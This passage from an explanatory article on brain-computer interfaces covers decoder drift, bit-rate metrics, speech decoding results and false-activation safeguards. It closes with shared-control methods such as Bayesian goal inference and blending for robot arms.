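new estimate = 4 + 1/3 × (10 − 4) = 6 cm/s

The new variance is (1 − 1/3) × 3 = 2, the same as at the start, so the gain will be 1/3 again at the next update.

This makes the cursor steadier, because the estimate moves only a third of the way toward any odd reading. It also makes the cursor slower to stop. Suppose the operator stops intending to move, and every later reading is zero. The estimate falls from 6 to 4, then to about 2.7 and 1.8, and takes six updates to drop below a tenth of its starting value. At one update every 20 milliseconds, the cursor keeps sliding for those 120 milliseconds. With a cleaner signal, whose readings have a variance of 2, the gain would settle at 1/2 and the same drop would take four updates. Better electrodes can therefore make a machine more responsive without any change to the computer.

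A real cursor moves in two dimensions and uses signals from dozens of electrodes or more, so the same two steps work with lists and tables of numbers instead of single numbers.

### What neural networks changed

The Kalman filter assumes that firing rates vary in proportion to velocity. It also reduces all past information to its latest estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate. These simplifications are often good enough for controlling a cursor. Speech is harder to decode because the neural activity for a sound depends on the sounds around it, and the decoder has to recognise patterns that unfold over hundreds of milliseconds.

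Neural networks can learn relationships of almost any shape and use a longer stretch of the recording. They can also replace some of the earlier steps. Meta describes a typing decoder, Brain2Qwerty v2, that works directly from raw brain signals, without hand-designed stages for detecting neural events. It uses magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Meta trained it on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, each of whom spent ten hours typing in the scanner. Because the volunteers were physically typing, the system has not yet been shown to help people who cannot type.

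A neural network needs much more calibration data than a Kalman filter, and its mistakes are harder to trace. An engineer can look at the gain of a Kalman filter and see why the cursor is sluggish, but can't find the cause by looking at the weights of a large network.

### Why yesterday's decoder fails today

Because cortical recordings drift, a decoder that works well one day may steer badly the next, even though the operator is doing the same thing. An implant can keep recording for years while the relationship between neural activity and intention changes. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, lists electrode position and the state of the person's body among the causes of this change.

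Suppose the resting rate at the single electrode in the earlier example rises overnight from 20 to 26 spikes a second. The decoder still treats 20 as rest, so it interprets the extra 6 as an intention to move right at 3 cm/s. The cursor drifts right whenever the operator relaxes, and she has to keep trying to move it left to hold it still.

Subtracting the electrode's new average, as Kunz and colleagues did, removes this kind of error. This correction isn't enough if the electrode has started to record a neuron that fires most for a different direction, because the old relationship between signal and direction no longer holds. The usual remedy is to recalibrate with new instructed movements, which interrupts the operator.

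Researchers have looked for ways to recalibrate the decoder during ordinary use. If the operator moves the cursor to a letter, selects it and doesn't delete it, the software can treat that letter as her intended target and use the preceding seconds as new training data. BrainGate lists a 2017 study that recalibrated the click decoder in this way, using data from practical use. The software will sometimes train on the wrong target, for instance when she notices a mistake but doesn't bother to fix it.

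Another approach is to train the decoder on enough data to cover most kinds of drift. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a network pretrained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans. Engineers can adapt such a network to a new person or task instead of training a new one from scratch.

Neuralink has tried something similar with far more data. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports, citing a company blog post of 1 October 2026, that participants have streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural data, over 9,000 of them from the first participant. Most of the data had no labels, because nobody had recorded what the person was trying to do at each moment. Neuralink therefore used self-supervised training, in which a network learns recurring patterns in the signals without being told what they mean.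 The resulting encoder turns the drifting neural activity into a more stable set of numbers, and a smaller decoder translates those into cursor movements.

According to Łysoń, participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on calibration, mostly in daily sessions of around ten minutes. The company says some now need only ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier.

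If these results hold up, someone living with an implant could pick up where she left off the day before, which would matter more to her than a faster cursor. But the results come from Neuralink's own technical post, and the largest gains apply only to some participants or to a single experiment.

It is less clear whether one person's data can help another. The News International reports that Neuralink transferred a model from participant P9 to participant P2 with 99% of its weights unchanged, and that the transferred model outperformed P2's existing decoder. But Łysoń reports that models trained on pooled data from several participants have not yet improved live control, so a new patient should still expect to calibrate the system herself.

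### How much information a command carries

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare interfaces. A system that chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time may be less useful than one that chooses among thirty options with 80% accuracy, and either may be too slow. The information transfer rate combines the number of options, the accuracy and the speed. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in a perfect choice between two equally likely options. For N possible commands and a probability P of decoding the right one, each choice conveys

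B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

The first term is the information in a perfect choice, and the other two subtract what the errors cost. Suppose an EEG system offers four commands, is right 80% of the time and takes 4 seconds for each choice. Then

B = log₂ 4 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂(0.2/3) ≈ 2 − 0.26 − 0.78 = 0.96 bits

Dividing by 4 seconds gives 0.24 bits per second. With one command in five wrong, more than half of the information is lost. Errors removed an even larger share in the augmented-reality study, whose EEG decoder chose between two actions with 70% accuracy on recorded data. By the same formula, each choice carried about 0.12 bits.

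The formula assumes all commands are equally likely and, when an error occurs, each wrong command is equally likely to be chosen. It also assumes the operator always wants to send a command, so it doesn't account for false activations.

Implants reach much higher rates. In 2017, BrainGate reported 39 correct characters a minute, or 3.7 bits per second. Tesla Mag (2026), which compiles Neuralink's announcements, cites the company's claim that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that several of its participants have reached this range. Both Tesla Mag and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) report that one of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week. The October post gives a new record of 11.32 bits per second, set by participant P15. Łysoń notes Neuralink's claim that this beats most able-bodied people, but warns that laboratories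 use different tasks and calculations.

At first sight, 8 to 10 bits per second is more than thirty times the rate of our EEG system. But researchers usually calculate cursor rates with a different formula. The operator selects squares on a grid, and the score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time in seconds

On a grid of 900 squares, one correct selection per second with no mistakes gives about 9.8 bits per second. Much of that number comes from the size of the grid. The two formulas also differ in how they count errors. With four commands and 50% accuracy, the first gives 0.21 bits per choice, while the second gives zero because every wrong selection cancels a right one. For the choice between coffee and water, the second formula gives zero however well the operator does, because it counts one of the two options as a delete key.

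ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* explains that neither number measures how much data the implant transmits. Both numbers also leave out delay. A system could complete one selection every second and still respond two seconds late if it handled several selections at once. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* criticizes companies for leaving delay out of the speeds they advertise. Paradromics, which competes with Neuralink, claims that its own implant achieves more than 200 bits per second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. But its benchmark measures how much information the device collects, not how many commands a person can give.

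Our operator needs one bit to choose her drink. A higher bit rate would help her write an email or guide the arm around a vase, but a short delay and fewer mistakes would help her more when choosing between the cups.

### Decoding speech

Speech decoding researchers usually report words per minute and the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of words the person meant to say. Progress has been quick. As recently as 2023, the leading systems with large vocabularies got about one word in four wrong.

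The best-documented improvement is Casey Harrell's implant, which has 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. *A Lost Voice Regained* explains how the decoder works. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, estimates which speech sounds he is attempting. A second program uses those estimates to produce the 100 most likely sentences. The system then ranks these, partly by the probability a large language model assigns to each, and a synthesiser reads out the top-ranked sentence in a copy of Harrell's voice from before his illness.

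The language model can reconstruct a sentence in which several sounds were unclear, but for the same reason its mistakes may look convincing. A listener would notice a garbled string of letters but can miss a wrong verb in a fluent sentence, and only Harrell knows what he meant. Very short sentences are harder for the system because they give the language model little context.

HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech* gives the figures from the peer-reviewed study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, though Harrell was attempting to speak rather than only thinking the words. After 30 minutes of calibration, the system decoded a 50-word vocabulary with 99.6% accuracy. The next day the team expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy was 90.2% after another 1.4 hours of training data. It later reached 97.5% and stayed there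 for more than eight months. Harrell averaged 32 words a minute in conversation. Christian Herff, a neuroscientist who did not take part, said in Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man* that the system could basically be called perfect, since able-bodied people make about as many mistakes when they read a paragraph aloud.

He has since become faster. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, produced over 183,000 sentences and averaged 56 words a minute. Few laboratory results have been tested so thoroughly in daily life, although only one person took part.

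Neuralink reports a higher speed on much thinner evidence. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* reports that one participant in the company's speech trial reached 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate in the first week of use, but that nobody has confirmed the result for other users. If the error rate counts wrong words, a listener would hear one about every 14 seconds, compared with one every 75 seconds at Harrell's earlier speed and accuracy. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) contrasts Neuralink's announcements with the peer-reviewed papers of academic teams. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, roughly the pace of conversation.

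People who can't speak can also type by attempting finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that matches these movements to the keys of an ordinary keyboard. A participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink claims up to 40 words a minute for a method based on imagining the movements of ten fingers. Typing is slower than decoded speech but easier to correct.

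### When equal accuracy hides unequal decoders

Most of these systems began with tests on recorded data. Researchers record a person following instructions, keep some of the trials out of the decoder's training, and count how many of those it classifies correctly. If the person's attention wandered and she imagined moving the wrong hand, the test counts the decoder's correct reading as an error. It also scores every output as a final decision, whereas a robot can collect many outputs before selecting a goal.

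*Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) examines this second problem. In its model, the robot never observes the operator's goal. It receives only a series of noisy guesses from the decoder, combines them, and heads for whichever goal currently seems most likely. The team measures the result by "regret", which is how much farther the robot is from the target than a robot that knew the goal from the start, added up over every step.

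In this setting, a decoder's usefulness depends on which goals it confuses. Suppose the operator can ask for ten objects, and the decoder recognises nine of them perfectly but outputs "coffee" whenever she wants water. It is 90% accurate, yet even a thousand repetitions would not reveal that she wants water, because the decoder gives the same output for both drinks. Another decoder might be right only half the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine objects. Over repeated attempts, the correct object would turn up nine times as often as any other, so the robot would soon identify it.

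Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every goal produces its own pattern of outputs, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. If any two goals produce the same pattern, regret keeps growing in proportion to time. Between these extremes, they measure how easily the decoder's outputs separate goals i and j with a quantity called Chernoff information, Γᵢⱼ. After t outputs, the risk of confusing the two is at most e^(−tΓᵢⱼ). Adding up these risks over all the steps and all the pairs gives a score for the whole decoder:

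U = (1/K) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1 / (e^Γᵢⱼ − 1)

Here K is the number of goals, and a lower score is better. An engineer can calculate the score from the decoder's confusion matrix, a table of how often the decoder produces each output for each true goal.

To isolate the effect, the team built five decoders for four goals, all exactly 50% accurate. In a simulated reaching task of 600 steps, the worst accumulated 7.2 times as much regret as the best. The team then compared two real decoders on EEG recordings from one person imagining four kinds of movement. Each decoder identified 20 of 57 trials correctly, or 35.1%. For the pair of goals that was hardest to separate with each decoder, the limit on the risk of confusion halved about every 43 outputs with the first decoder and every 99 with the second. On recordings the team had set aside, the second decoder produced 9.6 times as much regret as the first,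 and the score had correctly predicted which would do worse.

The EEG comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the better decoder was also more accurate on the recordings set aside, at 48.3% against 34.7%. The tie in the first test was partly an accident of having only about 14 trials per movement. Kim and colleagues present the pair as an illustration. In their larger tests, the score identified the worse of two equally accurate decoders about 77% of the time when decoders used different kinds of information, such as several types of sensor, but only 56% of the time, barely above chance, when all the decoders used the same EEG features. Someone choosing between two programs for the same EEG cap would therefore learn little from the score beyond what accuracy already shows. It should be more useful for deciding whether to add a different sensor.

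The proof also assumes that successive outputs are independent. Brain signals close together in time tend to be similar, so a hundred outputs carry less information than a hundred independent ones would. The proof further assumes that the operator's goal doesn't change during the task. If she switches from coffee to water, the evidence the robot has gathered for coffee counts against her new choice. With a decoder that confuses the two drinks equally often in both directions, a robot that has collected 40 outputs for coffee needs about 40 for water before the evidence is even.

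## Deciding whether a signal is meant as a command

A decoder that chooses between coffee and water will pick one even when the operator wants neither. In most experiments this does no harm, because the operator acts on a cue and the researchers score only what follows. At home she gets no cue and the machine receives her signals all the time, so it has to separate commands from everything else.

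In 2012, Lew and colleagues pointed out that designers of most brain-controlled robots assumed users wanted to operate them during set periods, whereas people move their arms sporadically and when they choose. Engineers call an interface asynchronous if it works without set periods. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) credits Mason and Birch with the first brain-controlled switch of this kind. They argued that a practical system must continuously distinguish intentional control from the idle state.

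The better an interface works, the more time it spends running while the user isn't giving commands. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that once Casey Harrell's carers could set up his speech implant system without a researcher present, he used it for an average of 9.5 hours a day and could keep it going for up to 19 hours. The speech decoder ran the whole time, including when he was listening to someone else.

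### Looking at a cup without asking for it

If a machine treats every look as a command, the operator cannot look at anything without issuing one. Eye-tracking researchers call this basic difficulty the "Midas touch" problem, after the king who turned everything he touched into gold. The operator can hardly train herself out of it, because she also needs her eyes to see.

Imagined movements have a similar problem, as in Mehta's chess example, where the interface might play a move that the player was only considering.

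One defence is to train the decoder to recognise rest, so that it can conclude that no command was given. In some systems, one program finds stretches of signal that contain a mental task, and a second works out which task it is. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that these systems can fail when a person is mentally active but not giving any command the decoder knows. Suppose an imagined left-hand movement means water, an imagined right-hand movement means coffee, and the operator imagines kicking a ball. She is not at rest, so the first program passes the signal on, and the second has to choose water or coffee. The paper therefore adds a test that rejects activity unlike the commands in the training data. This test will presumably also reject some real commands, especially on days when the operator's signals have drifted.

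### Thresholds and waiting

The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold. The decoder gives each command a probability, and the machine acts only if that probability is above a limit such as 0.9. A higher limit prevents more false activations but also blocks more real commands, starting with the faint ones. Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCommitSSM*, warn that these probabilities can be poorly calibrated, so commands given a probability of 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. The probabilities can also be unstable when a person moves from rest to action, which is when the machine must use them to decide whether to act.

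A dwell time filters out brief spikes by requiring the signal to last. Harrell selects on-screen buttons by looking at them for between half a second and a second, compared with three seconds for the objects in the augmented-reality study. The shorter time suits a screen, where a wrong selection is usually easier to undo than a robot arm's movement. Any dwell time delays every command, including those the machine would have read correctly at once.

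The same idea works for a decoder. If it produces a score every quarter of a second, requiring three high scores in a row adds half a second of delay. Suppose each score has a 5% chance of being high by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, three in a row would begin about once in 8,000 scores. Such runs are more common in practice because each score usually uses much of the same recording as the one before, so a cough that disturbs one will disturb the next.

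Separate thresholds for starting and stopping keep a machine from switching on and off repeatedly when the score hovers around the limit. Suppose an arm moves whenever the score is above 0.8, and four successive scores are 0.82, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79. The arm starts and stops twice within a second. If it instead starts above 0.8 and stops only below 0.5, the same scores start it once and it keeps moving. Engineers call this hysteresis. It makes the arm steadier but slower to stop, because when the operator changes her mind, her score has to fall below 0.5 before the arm responds.

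### A second signal, a switch or a wake phrase

Requiring two signals at once can prevent many more false activations. Suppose a sensor on the operator's jaw misfires ten times an hour, and she spends 5% of her time looking at one of the cups. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once every two hours. But the system will also miss more commands. If each signal catches 95% of her real commands, the two together catch about 90%. The estimate of false activations also fails when one activity produces both signals, as in the earlier biscuit example.

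Harrell's cursor has an on/off switch. Two decoders turn his imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks, but only after he activates them with a button that he selects by gaze. While they are off, he can imagine moving his hand without moving the pointer. Using the switch takes him up to a second each time, and he has to remember to do it. It gives no protection while the decoders are on, so it doesn't help an operator who leaves them on all afternoon.

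Card and colleagues put no such switch on the speech decoder, although Harrell could turn on a privacy mode that stopped the system from saving his data. Omitting the switch is reasonable for text that he can correct, especially since he can choose whether the synthesiser reads it aloud, but it would be much riskier for a robot arm.

A wake phrase is a switch that the operator works with the same signal she uses for commands. Neuralink has tried one alongside automatic speech detection. A gesture can serve the same purpose, and Sultan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Eddy and colleagues in which wake gestures eliminated false activations of an EMG interface during everyday activities that were not commands. The phrase or gesture has to be rare in ordinary life, so it tends to be long or awkward, and the operator has to produce it before she can give a command. The machine must still monitor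 for it all day, but it has only one distinctive pattern to recognise. All these safeguards apply before the machine accepts a command, whereas a request for confirmation comes afterwards, when a false activation has already interrupted the operator.

### NeuroCommitSSM

Sultan and colleagues built several of these safeguards into NeuroCommitSSM, a program that estimates both what a person wants a robot to do and when she is ready for it to act. They recorded 32 adults aged 18 to 46 using eight EEG electrodes, four EMG sensors on the arm and shoulder, and eye-tracking glasses. Each person performed five tasks 16 times: picking up a clock, retrieving a dropped bottle, switching a fan on or off, moving a plant on a shelf, and waving.

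Every 0.25 seconds, the program analyses the latest two-second window of data. It estimates the probability that the person is acting rather than resting, identifies the most likely task, and produces a readiness score between 0 and 1. The team trained this score on the time around the start of each movement. If the probability of action is too low, the program sets the score to zero. It issues a "commit", the go-ahead for the robot, once the score has stayed above an upper threshold for a set number of windows, and returns to "hold" when the score falls below a lower threshold.

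The team developed the program with 30 of the participants, each time testing it on a person whose data it had not been trained on. With all three kinds of sensor, it distinguished action from rest with 95% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives the two states equal weight. It still misclassified about 52 in every 1,000 rest windows as action. After the thresholds and dwell time were applied, there were 0.75 false commits per 1,000 rest windows. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts windows and the second counts starts, but the rules applied after the classifier evidently provide much of the protection.

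With all the sensors working, NeuroCommitSSM made 0.75 false commits per 1,000 rest windows, and a rival neural network made 8.56, about eleven times as many. The abstract instead compares 0.75 with 99.95, a more than hundredfold difference, but the rival's 99.95 comes from a test with EEG alone, in which NeuroCommitSSM made 0.29.

NeuroCommitSSM also missed most of the actions. It issued a commit in about 30% of trials with all sensors and about 18% with EEG alone, while the rival did so in 83% and 85%. Sultan and colleagues say they made the rules conservative on purpose, to reject brief spikes. But any decoder makes fewer false commits if it rarely commits. To show that NeuroCommitSSM recognises intention better, the team would have to adjust the programs to commit in the same share of trials and then compare their false commits.

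Most of the useful information came from the muscles, as expected, since the participants were moving their arms. Accuracy was 94.3% without EEG and 94.2% with EMG alone. Without EMG, it fell to 85.4%, and the program issued a commit in only 14% of trials. Our operator cannot move her arms, so the results without EMG are the better guide for her. The team has left tests with people who have motor impairments for later work.

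The last test used a real robot arm. A supervising program checked that the camera could see the target and that the arm could reach it without a collision. The team replayed 42 recorded trials from the two remaining participants under four sets of rules. When the arm started on readiness alone, it made five false starts and completed 17 of 42 tasks. When it started on the camera's checks alone, it moved during rest in every trial, because a cup can be within reach when nobody wants it. The full system, which also had an "assist" state to make the movement feasible before it began, made one false start and completed 41 tasks.

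The extra checks added about six seconds per completed task, compared with the version that used readiness alone. This figure corrects the averages reported by Sultan and colleagues. They counted failed trials as zero seconds, which makes the unreliable versions look fast. The full system's 41 successes are surprising because its decoder responded in under a third of trials in the main test, so these two people may have produced unusually clear signals.

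Because the robot responded to recordings, the test could not capture how people would react to its movements. A person who saw the arm start without her permission might tense up, which could produce more muscle activity and more false commits. She might also learn to keep still, or stop trusting the arm. A closed-loop test, in which she controlled the arm live, could detect these effects.

### How many activations are meant

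A rate of 0.75 in 1,000 sounds negligible until one counts the windows. Four windows a second make 14,400 an hour, so an hour of rest would contain

14,400 × 0.75 / 1,000 = 10.8 false activations

or one about every five and a half minutes, if the laboratory rate carries over to daily life.

Whether the operator could live with this depends on how often she gives real commands, which statisticians call the base rate. If she gives N commands an hour, the machine catches a share p of them, and it makes F false activations, then

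share of activations that she meant = Np / (Np + F)

The table applies this formula to three cases, treating the whole hour as rest when counting false activations. The 95% is an assumption, and the 30% is roughly the share of trials in which NeuroCommitSSM issued a commit.

| Commands an hour | Share caught | Correct activations | False activations | Share meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 10.8 | 64% |
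| 20 | 30% | 6 | 10.8 | 36% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 | 10.8 | 15% |

Even in the best case, more than one in three movements would be unintended. The last row is probably closer to an ordinary afternoon, in which the operator wants a drink now and then and otherwise wants the arm to stay still. The decoder is no worse in that row than in the first, but a larger share of the arm's movements is unintended because the operator gives fewer commands while the chances for a false detection stay the same.

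For 95% of activations to be intended when the operator gives 20 commands an hour, the machine could make only one false activation an hour. That is about 0.07 per 1,000 windows, less than a tenth of the measured rate. An on/off switch could reduce false activations to about one an hour without a better decoder, if the operator switched the arm on for only six minutes in each hour.

The true rate at home could differ a good deal from 10.8. The participants rested between set tasks in a laboratory, and someone who is eating or gesturing as she talks will produce signals that look more like commands. The rate also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.97 around the mean of 0.75, so some participants had hardly any false commits and others had far more than the average. The supervising program would block some false commits because no target was in reach, but it would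 help less if the operator kept a cup of coffee beside the arm.

### Keeping private speech private

Speech decoders must handle an especially busy idle state, because people hear, read and think words for much of the day. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan et al., 2026) treats detecting a person's state as auxiliary to decoding what she says, but the two tasks matter about equally for someone who leaves a decoder running all day.

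Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, measured false activations in two people who could no longer speak after a stroke and had electrodes on the surface of the brain. The team analysed long recordings in which the participants read articles, listened to podcasts or, in one case, recalled memories, without trying to speak. A detector trained only on attempted speech misfired as often as every 27 seconds for one participant and every three minutes for the other.

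The team included examples of listening in the detector's training data, and for one participant examples of reading as well. They also trained a second model to check each detected attempt, using about four seconds of data around it. The system passed the attempt on only if this model gave attempted speech a probability above 0.65.

With both changes, the system produced no false activations during 63 minutes of reading and listening, or during six minutes of recalling memories. It still detected 95.6% of one participant's attempts to speak and 98.0% of the other's. The abstract reports no false activations at all, but the results section reports one, triggered by a laugh. The test was also short, since a system that averaged nearly three false activations an hour would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing none in 63 minutes.

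The check required the system to wait 3 or 3.5 seconds after the start of each attempt. It added almost no delay here, since the program that identified the word needed the same stretch of data and the second model took only about a tenth of a second more. The wait would be a serious problem in a decoder like Harrell's, which shows words while he is still speaking.

Kunz and colleagues studied what decoders trained on inner speech produce when the user does not intend to speak. Besides the counting and memorised-arrow tasks, they asked two participants to clear their minds. The decoder still produced an average of 5.8 words per trial for one and 4.6 for the other, compared with 22.3 and 9.3 when they thought about something verbal, such as song lyrics. The team could not tell whether the words matched real thoughts, and withheld them to protect privacy. Whether they matched hardly matters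 for false activations, because in either case a synthesiser would read out words the user had not chosen to say.

The clear run of rising numbers in the counting result came from a decoder that could output only number words. With the usual large vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other, although each was counting at least ten shapes. An ordinary speech decoder would therefore have only occasionally revealed that they were counting.

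Kunz and colleagues trained an attempted-speech decoder to stay silent during inner speech. They gave it attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and imagined sentences labelled as silence. On recorded data, this largely stopped the decoder from producing output during inner speech, and it still decoded attempted speech about as well as before. Nobody has yet confirmed this in live use. The extra training may not always be necessary, since the team notes that an earlier attempted-speech system already showed high specificity without it.

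This method cannot protect someone who uses inner speech to give commands, because it would silence the commands too, so the team also tested a keyword. They used "chittychittybangbang", chosen because it is phonetically complex and people rarely say it. The software suppressed all output unless it detected the keyword at the start of a sentence. One woman imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 93% to almost 100%).

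"Correctly" here means only that the system produced some output after the keyword and none without it. In the sentences it let through, 43% of the words were wrong, even with a vocabulary of only 50 words. The woman also had to say six extra syllables in her head before each sentence.

The test was much easier than daily life in one respect, because half of the trials contained the keyword and the team had set its probability in the language model to match. At home, the keyword would come before only a tiny fraction of the sentences a person thinks. If the system wrongly unlocked for one private sentence in 100, and the participant thought 300 sentences in an hour, it would speak three of them aloud. The team could lower the keyword's probability in the model, but the system would then probably miss the keyword more often when she meant it. The test also included no long idle periods, and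 it did not cover what happens when someone merely thinks about the keyword, for instance while wondering whether she has locked the system.

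## Dividing the work between operator and machine

An operator could steer a robot arm all the way to a cup of coffee, or she could choose the coffee and let the machine guide the arm to it. Many systems fall between the two. Engineers call it shared control when the operator's commands and the machine's decisions together determine the action.

### From steering to delegating

Movement-level commands leave the operator the most freedom. She can stop halfway, go round the sugar bowl or nudge the cup aside without lifting it, even if no engineer planned for this. But the signal is noisy, and as Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *NI-ACT*, the user has to produce each approach, correction and grasp through neural signals, so decoding errors go straight into the arm's path. An arm also moves in more ways than most people can command at once. In one feeding experiment with a two-axis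 joystick, users had to switch between three control modes to control a single arm.

A machine can help in some ways without an estimate of the operator's goal. It can stop before it hits a table, or keep the hand on a straight line, as some surgical robots do. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that designers had used shared control mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and semi-autonomous navigation. The operator gives up little control, but she cannot push a door open with the arm if the software treats the door as an obstacle.

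Goal-level commands give the machine more control. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University have built a robot dog controlled by EEG. The person indicates where to go, and the dog plans the route, avoids obstacles and keeps its balance, according to AzerNEWS's *China develops mind-controlled robot dog*. The system recognises 11 commands with over 95% accuracy and responds about one second after the thought. Some of these commands, such as "forward" and turns, are closer to steering than to naming a destination. AzerNEWS does not report how many people were tested or how often the dog starts moving without a command.

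The operator can choose only goals that the designers included, and some goals are hard to list, such as exactly where to set down a cup or how large a bite of food to cut. If she delegates a whole task, such as making a drink, the machine chooses the intermediate goals too. It may take the wrong cup from the cupboard or add milk, though she gave no command about either.

| Command | Operator decides | Machine decides | Likely result of one misread signal |
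|---|---|---|---|
| "Move left at 5 cm/s" | Path, speed and grasp | How to turn the joints | A brief wobble |
| The same, with obstacle avoidance | Path, within limits | When to slow or stop | A brief wobble away from obstacles |
| "Fetch that cup" | Which object | Path and grasp | The wrong cup arrives |
| "Make me a drink" | The outcome | Objects, order and method | A series of unwanted actions |

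### Inferring the goal from part of a movement

The operator can also start a movement and let the machine work out where it is heading. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that does this for people with brain implants. The system assumes that a person takes a fairly direct route to her goal, so if the hand has moved well off the direct route to a glass of water, the water is probably not her goal.

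Bayes' rule turns this into a probability. It multiplies how well the movement so far fits each goal by how likely that goal was beforehand, which is called the prior:

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The software calculates the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results so that they add up to one. With distance as the measure of effort, the fit depends on how much longer the trip is through the hand's current position than in a straight line:

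P(movement | goal) ∝ exp(−(distance travelled + distance remaining − direct distance from the start))

Say both cups start 50 cm from the hand. The hand moves 20 cm and is now 31 cm from the coffee and 41 cm from the water. The full route to the coffee is then 51 cm, 1 cm longer than the direct route, and the full route to the water is 61 cm, 11 cm longer. If the software counts each 10 cm of extra distance as one unit, the fit is e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90 for coffee and e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33 for water. With equal priors, the probability of coffee is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.33), or about 73%.

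A prior based on the operator's habits makes this faster. If she asks for coffee four times as often as water, the same movement gives coffee a probability of 92%. But when she wants water and makes the mirror-image movement towards it, the software still gives coffee a probability of 60%. Muelling and colleagues avoided this in their tests by giving every object the same prior.

The calculation also assumes that the goal is on the list. If the operator is reaching for a biscuit that the camera has missed, the software still divides all the probability between the two cups, and it may assign a high probability to whichever is closer to the biscuit.

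### Blending two commands

Once the machine has a probable goal, it can calculate its own velocity for the arm and combine it with the operator's. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out a general form of this method, called blending, in 2013. In its simplest version, the arm's velocity is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) × u_operator + a × u_machine

Here a is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the operator steers alone) to 1 (the machine does). It usually rises as the machine becomes more confident about the goal. (Muelling and colleagues write the formula the other way round, with α as the user's share.)

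When the operator and the machine agree, blending works well, because the machine's steady command smooths out her noisy one. The trouble comes when they disagree. Let a be 0.7, and let both push towards the coffee at 10 cm/s, so the arm moves at 10 cm/s. The operator then remembers that the coffee is yesterday's and pulls back at 10 cm/s, while the machine keeps pushing forward:

u = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = −3 + 7 = 4 cm/s

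The arm slows down but keeps moving towards the cup. To hold it still, she would have to pull back at more than 23 cm/s, which she cannot do if the interface limits her to 10 cm/s. If a were 0.5, equal and opposite commands would cancel out, and she could reverse the arm only if a were below 0.5.

Muelling and colleagues included two protections against this. They guaranteed each user a minimum share of control, set to suit that person's needs and ability. They also raised the user's share when her command differed greatly from the machine's, so that she could override it. If her share rose from 0.3 to 0.7 in the example, the arm would back off at 4 cm/s. This second protection depends on the decoder, because a burst of noise can look like strong disagreement. The machine would then withdraw its help when the signal was worst.

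Another weakness is that their measure of confidence rises as the hand gets closer to a goal, even if the machine pushed it there. An early wrong guess can therefore reinforce itself. If the machine wrongly guesses that the operator wants the coffee, it moves the hand towards the coffee, the shorter distance makes the coffee look more likely, and the machine takes a larger share of the control.

The team tested the system with two people paralysed in all four limbs. One had received an implant two and a half years earlier and the other two months earlier. The participants controlled the hand's movement in three directions and the opening and closing of its fingers. Assistance improved their performance significantly and let them do some tasks that had been impossible. The first participant had practised the tasks while the team was developing the system, but the second had not tried them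 before the test sessions.

Averaging can also turn two good decisions into a bad one. If the operator steers left around a vase and the machine steers right, an equal blend of the two hits it. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, call this one of the two main drawbacks of blending, because the system never evaluates the combined action before carrying it out.

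### Helping before the goal is clear

The other drawback is that blending systems usually provide no help until their confidence in a single goal reaches a threshold. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, where people guided a fork to a bite of food with a joystick, one such system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that threshold and helped only 31% of the time. Several bites lay close together on the plate, so most of the movement looked much the same whichever one the person wanted.

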